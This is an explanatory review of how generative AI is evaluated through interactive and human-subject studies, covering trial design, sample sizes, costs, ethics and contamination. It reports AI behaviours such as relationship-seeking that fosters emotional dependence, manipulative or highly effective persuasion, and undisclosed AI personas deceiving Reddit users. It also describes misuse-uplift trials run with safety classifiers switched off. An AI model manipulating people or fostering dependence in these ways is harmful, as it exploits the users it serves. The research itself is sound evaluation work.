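# Interactive evaluation of generative AI: the problems of scale, common standards and regulatory use

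## What is an interactive evaluation, and what can it show that a benchmark cannot?

An evaluation of a generative AI system tests what the system can do and how it behaves. Developers, governments and academics rely on evaluations when judging whether a system is safe to release. Most are benchmarks, in which the tester sends the model a fixed set of prompts and scores its single reply to each. An interactive evaluation instead follows a conversation over many turns and examines how it affects the user.

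In *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) made an early case for testing people and models together. Their heavily revised 2025 version describes a hypothetical college student who talks to an AI companion every day for several months. Each reply passes a standard safety test when scored alone, but the system gradually shapes the student's decisions, and the student comes to depend on it emotionally. This is an example of interaction harm, which builds up through repeated exchanges and need not be visible in any one reply, so a test that scores replies one at a time can miss it.

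### Where the line runs

A static evaluation scores single responses to fixed prompts. An interactive evaluation captures exchanges of several turns and how the model and user affect each other. Human involvement alone does not make an evaluation interactive. A crowdworker who rates a thousand separate replies for toxicity is taking part in a static evaluation, because nothing the crowdworker does changes what the model writes next. A conversation between two language models can count as an interactive evaluation if one of them plays the user realistically and the researchers have checked the results against effects on real people.

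In 2024 Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues used "interactive" only for tests with human subjects, and in many of the 21 studies they reviewed, the subjects only read something a model had written, such as a persuasive message. Under the 2025 definition, a study of single messages is static even if people read them, while a validated simulation counts as interactive. This newer definition suits the study of dependence, which takes time to develop, better than the study of persuasion, since one message can sometimes change a person's mind.

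An interactive evaluation can measure how a model behaves without measuring how it affects people. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 six-turn conversations between ten models and a language model playing teenage or adult users. A second language model then judged the transcripts against 809 metrics of behaviour. The tested models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant evaluations and avoided the harmful one in only 53.1%. The simulated user had instructions to provoke a failure, so the second figure is not a rate of harm in ordinary use. Human experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases they reviewed, but they were assessing what the model did in the transcript, not anyone's wellbeing. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues write that such behaviours must ultimately be tied to validated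 human outcomes.

### What static tests leave out

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues make three criticisms of static tests in the revision, the most familiar being that the tests stop after one turn. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on this. In its test, AnthroBench, a language model plays the user in 960 five-turn dialogues with each model under test. The study tracked 14 behaviours that make a chatbot seem human, such as expressing empathy and claiming to have feelings or a body. For nine of the 14, at least half of the first appearances came after the first turn.

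A one-turn test would have missed all of those, but that doesn't show that conversation draws the behaviour out. If a behaviour was rare and equally likely at every turn, it would first appear after the opening turn in about four out of five of the dialogues where it occurred, because four of the five turns come later. There is better support for an effect of conversation in a second result, that a model which had behaved in a human-like way was more likely to do so again in its next reply. Even that could partly reflect the topic of the dialogue.

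Another complaint is that benchmarks assume one universal user. People differ in expertise, language and state of mind, and they give models different prompts. Models also respond differently depending on who the user appears to be. For example, some refuse dangerous requests more often for some apparent identities than for others, according to work that the 2025 revision cites. ImpactBench addresses a small part of this problem by running each scenario twice, once with a teenager and once with an adult who has the same goal. The models' results differed between the two.

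The most important criticism of benchmarks is about construct validity, or whether a measure captures what it is meant to measure. A static test can work for illegal or toxic content because the harm lies in the text, so classifying the text is sufficient. But *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) argues that manipulation takes two parties, and that an attempt succeeds only if a person changes their view. Counting manipulative sentences therefore measures how often a model attempts manipulation, but not how often it succeeds.

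Benchmark results can make a model look more harmful or more helpful than it is in use. A model that produces many falsehoods on a benchmark may do little damage if users notice and reject them. Users may also get little help from a model that scores well, as in a medical-advice trial where they did far worse than the model did alone. The same problem applies to misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring which malicious tasks a person and an AI system can accomplish together, whereas current benchmarks measure the model's output in isolation.

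### From model property to effect on the user

To close that gap, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues want researchers to write down a causal chain before they design a test. In this chain, a property of the model produces some observable behaviour, which then affects the user. The effect may be on the user's beliefs or mood, on what they do during or after use, or on the quality of what they and the model produce together. Researchers can use the chain to decide what to vary and what to measure.

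In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured every link from a model's property to its behaviour to its effect on people. The property was the strength of a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations that researchers can add or subtract to turn a trait up or down. They made five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model, ranging from cold and formal (strength −1) to warm and intent on a relationship (strength +1). In a calibration study with 297 people, relationship-seeking behaviour rose linearly with the vector's strength, while the coherence of the text barely changed. To measure the effect, the researchers had 2,028 British adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants reported weekly how sad they felt when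 the conversations ended, which the researchers call separation distress, and at the end of the study they could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the model.

People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale in the first session, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Separation distress was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions over the month, and it grew even as their appeal faded. A score for a single reply could not have shown this. However, the extra growth in distress was small and only just statistically significant, and the final week accounted for much of the rise. Relationship-seeking had no discernible effect on emotional or social health over the month.

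A parallel study gave 1,506 other people a single conversation. Participants in the month-long study were twice as likely to say goodbye, and the strength of the vector affected who said goodbye only in that study. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so this comparison cannot prove that repetition caused the differences.

Kirk and colleagues also had a language model score 100 released models for relationship-seeking, and the median model of 2025 corresponded to a strength of 0.28. In the trial, attachment peaked at a strength of 0.5. The trial links a static score to an effect on people, which is probably the most useful thing an expensive trial can do for a cheap test. The conversion assumes that relationship-seeking in other models affects people as it does in a steered Llama.

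The choice of measure depends on the harm. For overreliance, the 2024 paper outlines an experiment in which hiring managers choose candidates with or without a language model. One of its measures is weight of advice, which is how far the model's score moves the final decision. The experiment would compute this separately for cases where the model was right and cases where it was wrong.

### People, simulations and records

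Evidence about the chain can come from live participants, from simulated users or from records of conversations that have already taken place.

Live participants are the only users researchers can both assign to a condition and question before and after the conversation. But they are expensive, and someone paid to chat for 15 minutes may not behave like someone who chose to open a companion app.

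Records of real conversations are realistic, and there are so many of them that they include rare events that are unlikely to appear in an experiment with a thousand people. But researchers do not control the conditions, which makes it hard to separate cause from effect. For example, the records may link heavy use of AI companions to loneliness without showing which came first, since lonely people may seek out companions. Companies hold the most complete records and have privacy and commercial reasons not to share them. The public collections come from volunteers, who may not be typical users.

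With simulated users, researchers can choose how each conversation starts and repeat it with every new model at little cost. They can also study situations that would be wrong to stage with real people, such as a teenager's growing attachment to a chatbot. The weak point of simulated users is their realism. Even a more realistic one could not become dependent on anything. Simulations can help establish what a model does over a conversation, but evidence of how the conversation affects users has to come from real people.

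### One small trial and three kinds of validity

AnthroBench combines two of these sources, and its human part is a good small example of a randomised controlled trial (RCT). In an RCT, researchers assign people to conditions at random, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start and a later difference can be attributed to the condition. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues recruited 1,101 adults through Prolific, a platform for paid study participants, and randomly assigned each to one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024. One version was instructed to behave in a human-like way often, and the other to do so rarely. After talking with the model for 10 to 20 minutes, participants filled in a questionnaire on how human it seemed. On a five-point scale, the average was 4 for the first version and 3.25 for the second. At the study's rate of 20 dollars an hour, pay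 for the conversations alone would be roughly 3,700 to 7,300 dollars.

The control condition is what the comparison group gets, which here is the less human-like version. It determines what question a trial can answer. This trial compares two styles of chatbot, so it cannot show whether using a chatbot is better or worse than not using one. A human uplift study, which measures what access to an AI system adds to people's abilities, might give its control group only internet search.

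*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) sets out the standard ways such a trial can mislead. Construct validity is also a concern for the questionnaire, because people might tick "human-like" out of politeness. The AnthroBench researchers therefore also had participants describe the chatbot in a short paragraph, and a program estimated from the wording whether they were treating it as a person or a thing. Both measures gave results in the same direction, but neither measures dependence.

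A study has internal validity if the AI system, and not something else in the study, caused the difference between groups. Random assignment rules out most other causes, but internal validity can still fail if the developer updates the model halfway through, if more people drop out of one group than the other, or if members of a control group meant to work without AI use it anyway (contamination). A short session with a fixed model version avoids most of these problems. The trial cannot show which feature of the human-like version made the difference, since instructions to sound human may also change the length or warmth of the replies.

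External validity is whether the result holds for other people, settings, models and times. The trial's participants were proficient in English, were 36 years old on average, and had one conversation with one model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises treating any single study as evidence about a specific configuration, which seems right here. The trial also compared two versions made to differ sharply, so it supports the claim that a large gap in AnthroBench scores goes with a gap in how people see the system. The four commercial models in the benchmark had similar profiles, and it is still unclear whether small gaps between such models matter to anyone.

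### From the 2024 paper to the 2025 revision

In 2024, Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues were still defending the basic idea of involving people in evaluations. They answered objections about cost, replicability when companies change their models without notice, samples drawn mostly from rich Western countries, and ethics. They proposed shared protocols and test suites, reporting standards like those for medical trials, and wider recruitment.

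The revision begins with two ethical questions: how to study dependence without causing it, and when a simulated user may replace a human participant. It then covers access to the conversation data that companies hold, and infrastructure, since current platforms mostly support single sessions. It ends with how to produce findings that someone can act on, because outsiders know little about how companies and governments use evaluation results. Cost no longer has its own heading, but it is still a problem, given that Kirk and colleagues planned 21 sessions for each of their 2,028 participants.

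## How many people, how much money and whose permission does a study need?

Few studies reach the size of that month-long trial. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who had run human uplift studies of language models or were running one in the summer of 2025. The team, led from the research institute RAND, began with published studies and asked interviewees to suggest further names (snowball sampling). About a third of the 53 people it approached agreed. Fourteen of the 16 worked at American institutions and one worked at an AI company, so the findings cover academic and non-profit research better than companies' in-house work.

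The interviews covered 16 studies. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven tested, at least in part, whether AI could help an attacker. The smallest study had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000. The median was 110, and three studies had more than 1,000. For security or commercial reasons, the researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies at all.

### Narrow tasks and stand-in participants

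Someone planning an attack could take many routes to the same goal, but a study can test only one or two. One interviewee warned that finding no uplift on the tested route does not rule it out on the others. Another, who was working on a cybersecurity study, worried that the laboratory set-up might not resemble real networks, in which case nobody should care about the result. A large uplift on one realistic route is a cause for concern whatever happens on the others, so a study of narrow tasks gives stronger evidence when its result is alarming than when it is reassuring.

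The right participants are also hard to find. Researchers can't recruit terrorists or criminal hackers, so they use students or professionals, who have different motives and constraints. They can't easily tell which way this biases the result, since a student may be less determined than an attacker but better educated. Even law-abiding experts can be hard to recruit. One interviewee who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers cost too much.

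### How the numbers grow

The number of people a study needs depends mostly on how small an effect it must be able to detect. When the outcome is success or failure, a standard approximation is:

n per group = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the expected success rates without and with AI. The value of z_α/2 depends on the risk researchers accept of reporting an effect when there is none, and is 1.96 for a 5% risk. The value of z_β depends on the statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of the given size if it exists. For 80% power, z_β is 0.84.

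Suppose 5% of people succeed at a task without AI and the researchers want to be able to detect a rise to 10%. The first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. The second is 0.0475 + 0.09 = 0.1375, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The answer is about 430 people per group, or 860 in all. Because the difference is squared, small effects quickly become expensive:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People per group |
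|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7.5% | 1,468 |
| 5% | 10% | 432 |
| 5% | 23% | 55 |
| 50% | 55% | 1,562 |
| 50% | 75% | 55 |

If the median study in the RAND interviews had two equal groups, each would have 55 people. It could then reliably detect a rise from 5% to 23%, or from 50% to 75%, but not rises much smaller than these. Small studies can still be useful when only large effects matter, but a null result from one is weak evidence of safety.

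These figures are for one model, one task and one kind of user. A regulator might want separate answers for four models in three domains, in three countries, and for both novices and experts. A single control group can serve all four models, so each combination of domain, country and user group needs five groups of 430, or 2,150 people. There are 18 such combinations, for a total of 38,700 people. The regulator would also be making 72 comparisons, and at the 5% level three or four would appear to show an effect by chance even if AI made no difference anywhere. Correcting for this would require still more participants.

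A regulator could do without most of those participants by accepting an average across countries or user groups. But an average can hide important differences, such as when an AI system helps experts a great deal and novices not at all. If the difference between two groups is as large as the average effect, detecting it takes about four times as many people in total as detecting the average effect.

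### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of AI assistance in a biology laboratory based these calculations on the wrong success rates. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked on five tasks that together stand in for the laboratory skills involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and staff who did not know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

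The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The researchers had planned for 40.4% and 18.8%. Experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had forecast 27% and 12%, which was also far too high. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own summary, points out that with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead.

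The trial ruled out a gain as large as the 21.6 percentage points assumed in its plan. A rough calculation from the published counts gives a 95% interval from a loss of about 10 points to a gain of about 7. But the trial did not rule out the planned relative gain, in which AI would multiply the success rate by 2.15. The interval for that ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting the effect. If AI had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%.

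Because the main measure was so uninformative, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model that used the results for each task to inform the estimates for the others. They estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. The 1.4 figure is the best single estimate from the trial, but its interval runs from a moderate handicap to a substantial gain, and the researchers chose the analysis after the fact. The interval's upper limit also depends on the assumption that the tasks are similar enough to pool.

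The AI group did better on some finer measures. In cell culture, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps across four tasks. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task must have passed the first four. Still, measuring progress step by step captures information that a pass-or-fail outcome misses, and several researchers in the RAND interviews recommended it.

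It is unclear how much of this carries over to a real threat. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, so participants never had to obtain them. Participants were novices, and the trial did not test whether AI helps trained biologists. The models' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) were switched off, which makes the small effect more reassuring. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and better-trained users might have got more help. Participants could switch between models from three companies, including models released during the trial, so the result cannot be attributed to any one model.

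*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found a much bigger effect on computer-based tasks. It compared novices with and without language models on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The two results are compatible, since answering a question about laboratory work is a different skill from doing it. But a lack of hands-on skill may not fully explain the weaker laboratory result, because the models in that trial often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials for one of the core tasks. A later analysis of the transcripts by the biosecurity group SecureBio and RAND, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

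Future trials can base their plans on realistic figures. If AI raised the success rate on the core tasks from 6.6% to 8.7%, roughly the proportional gain the pooled model estimated for those tasks, a trial would need about 2,500 people per group to detect the difference with 80% power. No laboratory is going to train 5,000 novices, so a practical trial would need easier tasks, more time or an outcome that captures partial progress.

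### Thousands of short conversations

Persuasion is much easier to study at scale. In June 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and the University of Oxford released a preprint that they later extended with a follow-up survey. The current version, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 persuadees, the people whom AI or human persuaders tried to convince. In the first three experiments, each persuadee rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, had a text conversation with an AI system or a person arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

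The human persuaders included ordinary participants, winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional charity canvassers. AI moved opinion further than any of these groups, and it beat the debaters by 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 6.1). In the fourth experiment, the people being persuaded could give away any part of a £1 bonus, and those who talked to AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to a canvasser.

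These experiments get more information from each participant than the laboratory trial could. A conversation on policy took a median of 14 minutes, compared with up to 156 hours in the laboratory. The opinion scale is fine enough to record small shifts, and the researchers also ask for people's opinions beforehand so that they can adjust for them. Most persuadees took part more than once, on different issues. Hackenburg and colleagues did not calculate a sample size in advance. They recruited as many people as the participant pool, schedule and budget allowed, aiming for about 1,000 conversations with each type of human persuader.

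Numbers like these let researchers test why AI persuades, as well as whether it does. In the second experiment, one group talked to an AI system whose messages had to be about as short and slow as a debater's. With these limits, the AI's advantage over coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, which suggests that AI persuades largely by supplying more information. But the limits change more than the number of claims, so this is strong evidence that speed and length matter and weaker evidence that the claims do.

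A study can include many conversations but few persuaders. In the third experiment, 19 canvassers held 975 conversations, or about 51 each. The statistical model allowed for differences between canvassers, but more conversations with the same 19 would not make them representative of the profession. The people they tried to persuade were all volunteers in a paid online study, talking to strangers. Recruiting more such volunteers would narrow the margin of error, but it would not show how people respond when they come across the same arguments unprompted or hear them from a friend.

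Each study also included only one conversation per issue, which limits what the experiments can show about lasting influence. In September 2026, 2,782 persuadees from the policy experiments rated their opinions again, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among them, AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of repeated conversations is still unknown.

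### What studies cost

Hackenburg and colleagues paid persuadees about £12 an hour. At the median lengths, pay for the conversations would come to roughly £50,000, not counting surveys, bonuses, waiting time or staff. The expert canvassers earned £140 an hour, and on the same assumptions their side of about 2,000 conversations would cost around £56,000. Hiring 19 skilled people for the comparison may have cost as much as paying all 6,923 persuadees for their time in conversation. The debaters earned £30 an hour and each did about eight hours of paid preparation before the first experiment, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best performers.

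The laboratory trial cost 1.9 million dollars and took a team of four more than a year, according to an account by one of its senior researchers at METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. That is about 12,400 dollars per participant. A trial with 5,000 people would cost less than the roughly 62 million dollars this average implies, because METR says that most of the costs were fixed, but spending on laboratory space, materials and participants' pay would still grow.

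METR argues that money is less of an obstacle than people assume, and that skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, are scarcer than funds. It compares the trial with two well-known biology benchmarks, which it estimates cost $0.4 million and $2.9 million to build. The comparison slightly favors trials, because a benchmark can test every later model for very little money, whereas a trial has to recruit again. METR responds that models now outgrow most benchmarks within months, so benchmarks cost more per year of useful life than they appear to.

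METR also says that adding another AI model is straightforward once participants are in place. This is true if the new model joins the set that the AI group may use. But finding out whether one model is more dangerous than another requires a separate group of participants for each model, and the full sample size requirement applies again.

Some designs are much cheaper. An informal estimate on an online forum puts the cost of testing a new model with software engineers at about 10,000 dollars. It assumes 50 coding tasks that each take an engineer with AI an hour, which implies pay of about 200 dollars an hour. Using experts in a field such as cybersecurity could cost ten times as much. The estimate comes from a proposal, not a completed study, and it covers only one engineer per task, although the proposal suggests that two or three might be necessary. The study would have no control group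 and would instead compare the engineers' times with existing estimates of how long the tasks take without AI. It could track progress from one model to the next, but it couldn't support a causal claim the way a randomised trial can.

Nobody has yet found a good way to run the studies at the other end of the range. METR expects research on whether AI helps expert teams design new weapons to be considerably harder than the novice trial. Such teams are difficult to recruit, success in original research is hard to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

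### Studying harm without causing it

Both large studies needed permission before they could begin. An institutional review board, which checks whether research treats its participants properly, approved the laboratory trial, and a separate biosafety committee reviewed it. An advisory board of outside experts weighed the risks of publishing the results and authorised publication. Two funders, one of them the AI industry's Frontier Model Forum, each had a representative on that board but no authority over the design. An Oxford ethics committee and the AI Security Institute's own research board approved the persuasion experiments.

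Researchers usually study a dangerous ability by replacing the dangerous part with something harmless. Hong and colleagues used harmless biological materials and deliberately chose tasks that did not combine into a working procedure. This protected participants and the public, but it is also one reason the trial cannot show that anyone could complete a real project. Persuasion researchers similarly use ordinary policy questions and small donations. A study of whether AI could talk people out of their savings would be more relevant to fraud, but no ethics committee should approve one in which participants actually lose their savings.

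Researchers can't study emotional dependence through a harmless substitute, because the attachment is itself the outcome. They can limit the length of exposure, monitor participants each week and stop if someone's condition worsens. They can also recruit people who already use a companion app and assign some of them to a less engaging version, which adds no new exposure. This design would answer a slightly different question, though, because losing a familiar companion may itself be distressing.

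Consent is difficult when knowing the purpose of a study would change how people behave. The persuadees in the Oxford experiments gave informed consent to take part, but the researchers did not tell them whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. Ethics committees often accept this if the risk is low and participants get an explanation afterwards, known as debriefing. In a persuasion study, a good debriefing would reveal who or what the participant had been talking to and correct any false claims their partner had made. The persuadees could hardly have corrected these themselves, because whether they felt that their partner had lied had almost no connection with how much of what the partner claimed was inaccurate.

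Debriefing conflicts with measuring how long an effect lasts. Researchers who correct false beliefs at the end of the session cannot find out whether those beliefs would have lasted ten months, but waiting to correct them leaves people misinformed for that time. A compromise is to correct false statements of fact straight away and follow up only on opinions, though this may underestimate how long influence lasts.

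Children and vulnerable adults raise the hardest problem. American federal rules generally require a parent's permission and the child's own agreement, and they restrict risky research that offers the child no direct benefit. The laboratory trial and the persuasion experiments accepted only adults. Researchers who study companion chatbots may also want to screen out people with serious mental illness. These exclusions are reasonable, but they remove the people most likely to be harmed, so a trial that finds no harm among healthy adults is weak evidence that a chatbot is safe for a lonely 14-year-old.

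The AI Security Institute does not let Hackenburg and colleagues share most of their transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with their persuasive effect could help someone train a more persuasive model. The team published 24 examples and the data behind its statistics, so other researchers can check the calculations but cannot read most of the conversations.

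### Research that nobody has to approve

Much company research needs no outside permission. In the United States, federal regulations called the Common Rule cover research on people that the government funds or carries out. They generally don't apply to studies that companies pay for themselves, though tests of products such as drugs and medical devices have their own rules. A few states go further, including Maryland, which extends the federal standards to all research on people. Companies also routinely compare versions of a product on live users, and they rarely class this as research. For example, a chatbot developer could give half its users a warmer version to see whether they return more often, an experiment that would go before a review board at a university.

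This gap existed before chatbots. In 2014, researchers from Facebook and Cornell University reported that they had altered the news feeds of 689,003 users to see whether the emotional tone of posts affected what people wrote. The journal that published the study later noted that Facebook, as a private company, had not been required to follow the Common Rule. Companies can choose to submit to review, as Google DeepMind did with its manipulation studies.

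Review does not always prevent an unethical study either. For about four months from November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. The researchers did not tell users about the experiment, and the forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments. Some accounts claimed to belong to a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some replies, a language model first guessed the user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts.

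The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, after the researchers had told them about it. The university's ethics committee had seen the plans and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not binding. According to the moderators, the team switched to personalised arguments without consulting the committee again. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team agreed not to publish.

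The experiment was more realistic than paid studies because its subjects were arguing about things they cared about and did not know that anyone was measuring them. But because it was secret, nobody could refuse to take part, and the researchers eventually lost their result. The Oxford team also concealed the persuader's identity, but its subjects had agreed to be in a study.

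## How can a study keep up when the model and its users keep changing?

A human study tests one version of a model with one group of people, and both may have changed by the time anyone reads the results. For example, the laboratory trial of novices took place in summer 2025, but its results came out in February 2026, after AI companies had released newer models.

### Repeating a study on a new model

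An engineer can rerun a benchmark on a new model overnight, but a human study needs new participants, because the original ones have already practised the tasks. Paskov and colleagues interviewed an academic who said that reviewers still ask why a study did not also try another model.

Researchers could save money by recruiting only a new AI group and comparing it with the old control group, but the comparison would mix the effect of the model with other changes. The new participants will probably have more experience with AI, and search engines and websites will have changed as well.

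Comparing two complete studies from different years can also mislead. Suppose 10% of people succeed at a task with ordinary tools and 30% with AI, and three years later the figures are 35% and 50%. The gain from AI has fallen from 20 points to 15, but the share who succeed with AI has risen by two-thirds. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. For a misuse risk, the share who succeed may matter more than the gain, so researchers should report both.

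The cleanest way to compare two models is to randomly assign people to one or the other in the same study. Researchers testing a new model can also give one group the old model, to link the new results to earlier ones. This works only if the developer still offers the old model.

### When the model changes midway

A model can change during a study without anyone telling the researchers. An interviewee who was preparing a cybersecurity study noticed that a public model had begun to refuse more requests, although its name had not changed. The team could no longer access the earlier version. In such cases the developer may have altered the model itself, its hidden instructions, its safety filters or a connected tool.

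If participants in the AI group get different versions at the same time, they are no longer receiving the same treatment, which weakens internal validity. If the whole group switches on the same day, the comparison with the control group can still be sound, but it measures the effect of a changing system. That weakens construct validity if the researchers meant to study one particular model. The risk of either problem is small in an hour-long experiment but substantial in a three-month study.

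The best protection is a model snapshot, a fixed version of the model and its settings. Researchers can keep their own snapshot of an open-weight model, such as the Llama model in the month-long companionship trial. For a commercial model, they need the developer to promise not to change the model or its settings until the study ends. Running the fixed version takes up computing capacity, and the developer may find it hard to keep the promise if it discovers a dangerous flaw that needs fixing at once.

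Researchers without a snapshot of the model can log version numbers, settings and dates, and send the model the same test prompts every day. If the logs reveal a change, the researchers can analyse the sessions before and after it separately, with fewer participants in each part, but they can't use the logs to restore the old version. Even with a snapshot, a long study may end with a precise answer about a model that few people still use.

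### Control groups that use AI

The control group in a drug trial usually can't get the drug, but anyone with a phone can use most chatbots. One interviewee therefore expected much more cheating in AI studies. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that control participants may use AI after hours. They can also pick up AI advice by talking to people in the AI group (spillover). Both problems damage internal validity and usually make AI look less useful than it is, which in a misuse study could make a dangerous model look safe.

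*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports an online experiment in which some people in the control group may have used AI. During the task, 31% of the control group left the page. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the group and suspected another 7% because their text had lengthened as abruptly as it did for people using the study's AI assistant. In the AI group, 84% used the assistant.

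If assignment affects people only through their use of AI, and AI helps all its users equally, the expected result is:

difference between groups = (share using AI in AI group − share using AI in control group) × effect of using AI

If 84% of the people assigned to use AI and 13% of the control group use it, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 7.1 points, and detecting it would take about twice as many people as it would if everyone complied. Researchers can estimate the effect of use by dividing the observed difference by 0.71, the difference between the two rates of use, but this requires an accurate count of who used AI.

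It may be impossible to count how many participants in a study follow the AI policy they are assigned. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) assigned reviewers at ICML, a machine-learning conference, to different policies on language models. Some reviewers did not fully follow their policy, and the researchers were unsure how many did. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving reviewers a policy, which is useful to conference organisers but is weaker evidence about the effect of any particular use of AI.

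Regrouping participants by whether they actually used AI undoes the random assignment. Doctors who consult an AI system, for example, may be more or less skilled than those who don't, or may be facing harder cases. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), which includes a randomised study of 101 physicians, reports such an analysis and labels it exploratory and non-causal.

The interviewees preferred to prevent cheating, or at least detect it. Researchers can hand out restricted laptops, block AI sites on the network and monitor what participants do. These measures cost money, reduce privacy and make the work less natural, and they don't stop participants from using AI on a phone at home. Teams can also keep the groups apart by scheduling them at different times, although this lengthens the study and gives the model more time to change.

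A much cheaper option is an amnesty question, in which researchers ask participants after the study whether they broke the rules and promise not to penalise them. Some will still lie or forget. Dropping those who confess can also leave a control group that no longer matches the AI group, because the people who turned to AI may have been the most determined or the most stuck. It is safer to keep everyone in the main analysis and use the answers to estimate the amount of contamination.

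Paying participants a bonus for success makes them more like motivated attackers, but it also gives the control group a reason to cheat, which can undermine all of these measures.

A control group may be using AI even if it follows every rule, because search engines now include AI features and websites publish AI-written text. This damages construct validity, since "without AI" no longer describes what the group received. Some studies define the control condition as "2023 level online resources", a phrase that McCaslin and colleagues take from Anthropic. Recreating the internet of 2023 requires blocking some search engines and sites, and even then the result is approximate.

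The right control group depends on the question. Researchers who want to know how much AI in general adds to a threat need a control group with as little AI as possible. Those who want to know what a new model would add for people who already have AI should give the control group today's tools, perhaps including older chatbots. One interviewee pointed out that studies of Copilot, an AI coding assistant, were comparing it with editors that already completed lines of code automatically. Stating which tools the control group had takes little effort and prevents some misreadings, but it doesn't make studies with different control groups comparable.

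### Skill and expectations

How much people gain from AI depends on how well they use it. The one interviewee who worked at an AI company expected little benefit for someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. External validity suffers if participants are more or less skilled than the people the study is meant to represent. Internal validity can suffer if the users in one group happen to be more experienced, which is a serious risk in a study with only 20 people.

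Researchers can deal with the second problem by stratifying, which means sorting participants by AI skill and then randomising within each level. They need a good test of skill, though, and hours of past use are a crude substitute. A small study may also have very few people at each level. Stratifying doesn't help if the study includes no highly skilled users.

Training can raise participants' skill. But training only the AI group might also teach that group something about the subject of the test, so McCaslin and colleagues suggest training both groups. Trained participants are less typical of today's users, which is a drawback if the study is about ordinary use.

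Participants also usually know which condition they are in. The Oxford persuasion researchers could hide whether a partner was a person or an AI system, but no one can secretly give a person a chatbot to work with. People who expect AI to help may try harder or trust a bad answer. Those without it may give up early or work harder to prove they don't need it. These reactions threaten internal validity if researchers attribute the whole difference to the model's abilities. They also limit external validity when two studies describe the AI to participants differently.

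Assessors can score the results without knowing who had AI, as they did in Hong and colleagues' trial, but this removes bias only from the scoring. Researchers can also ask participants beforehand how much they expect AI to help. The effect of these expectations doesn't always need to be removed, since people outside a study have them too. If researchers want to know how a product affects its users, the users' confidence in it is part of the effect.

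### METR's trial of software developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) dealt with several of these problems in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* by randomising tasks instead of people. They recruited 16 open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and paid them 150 dollars an hour. Each developer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, with equal probability.

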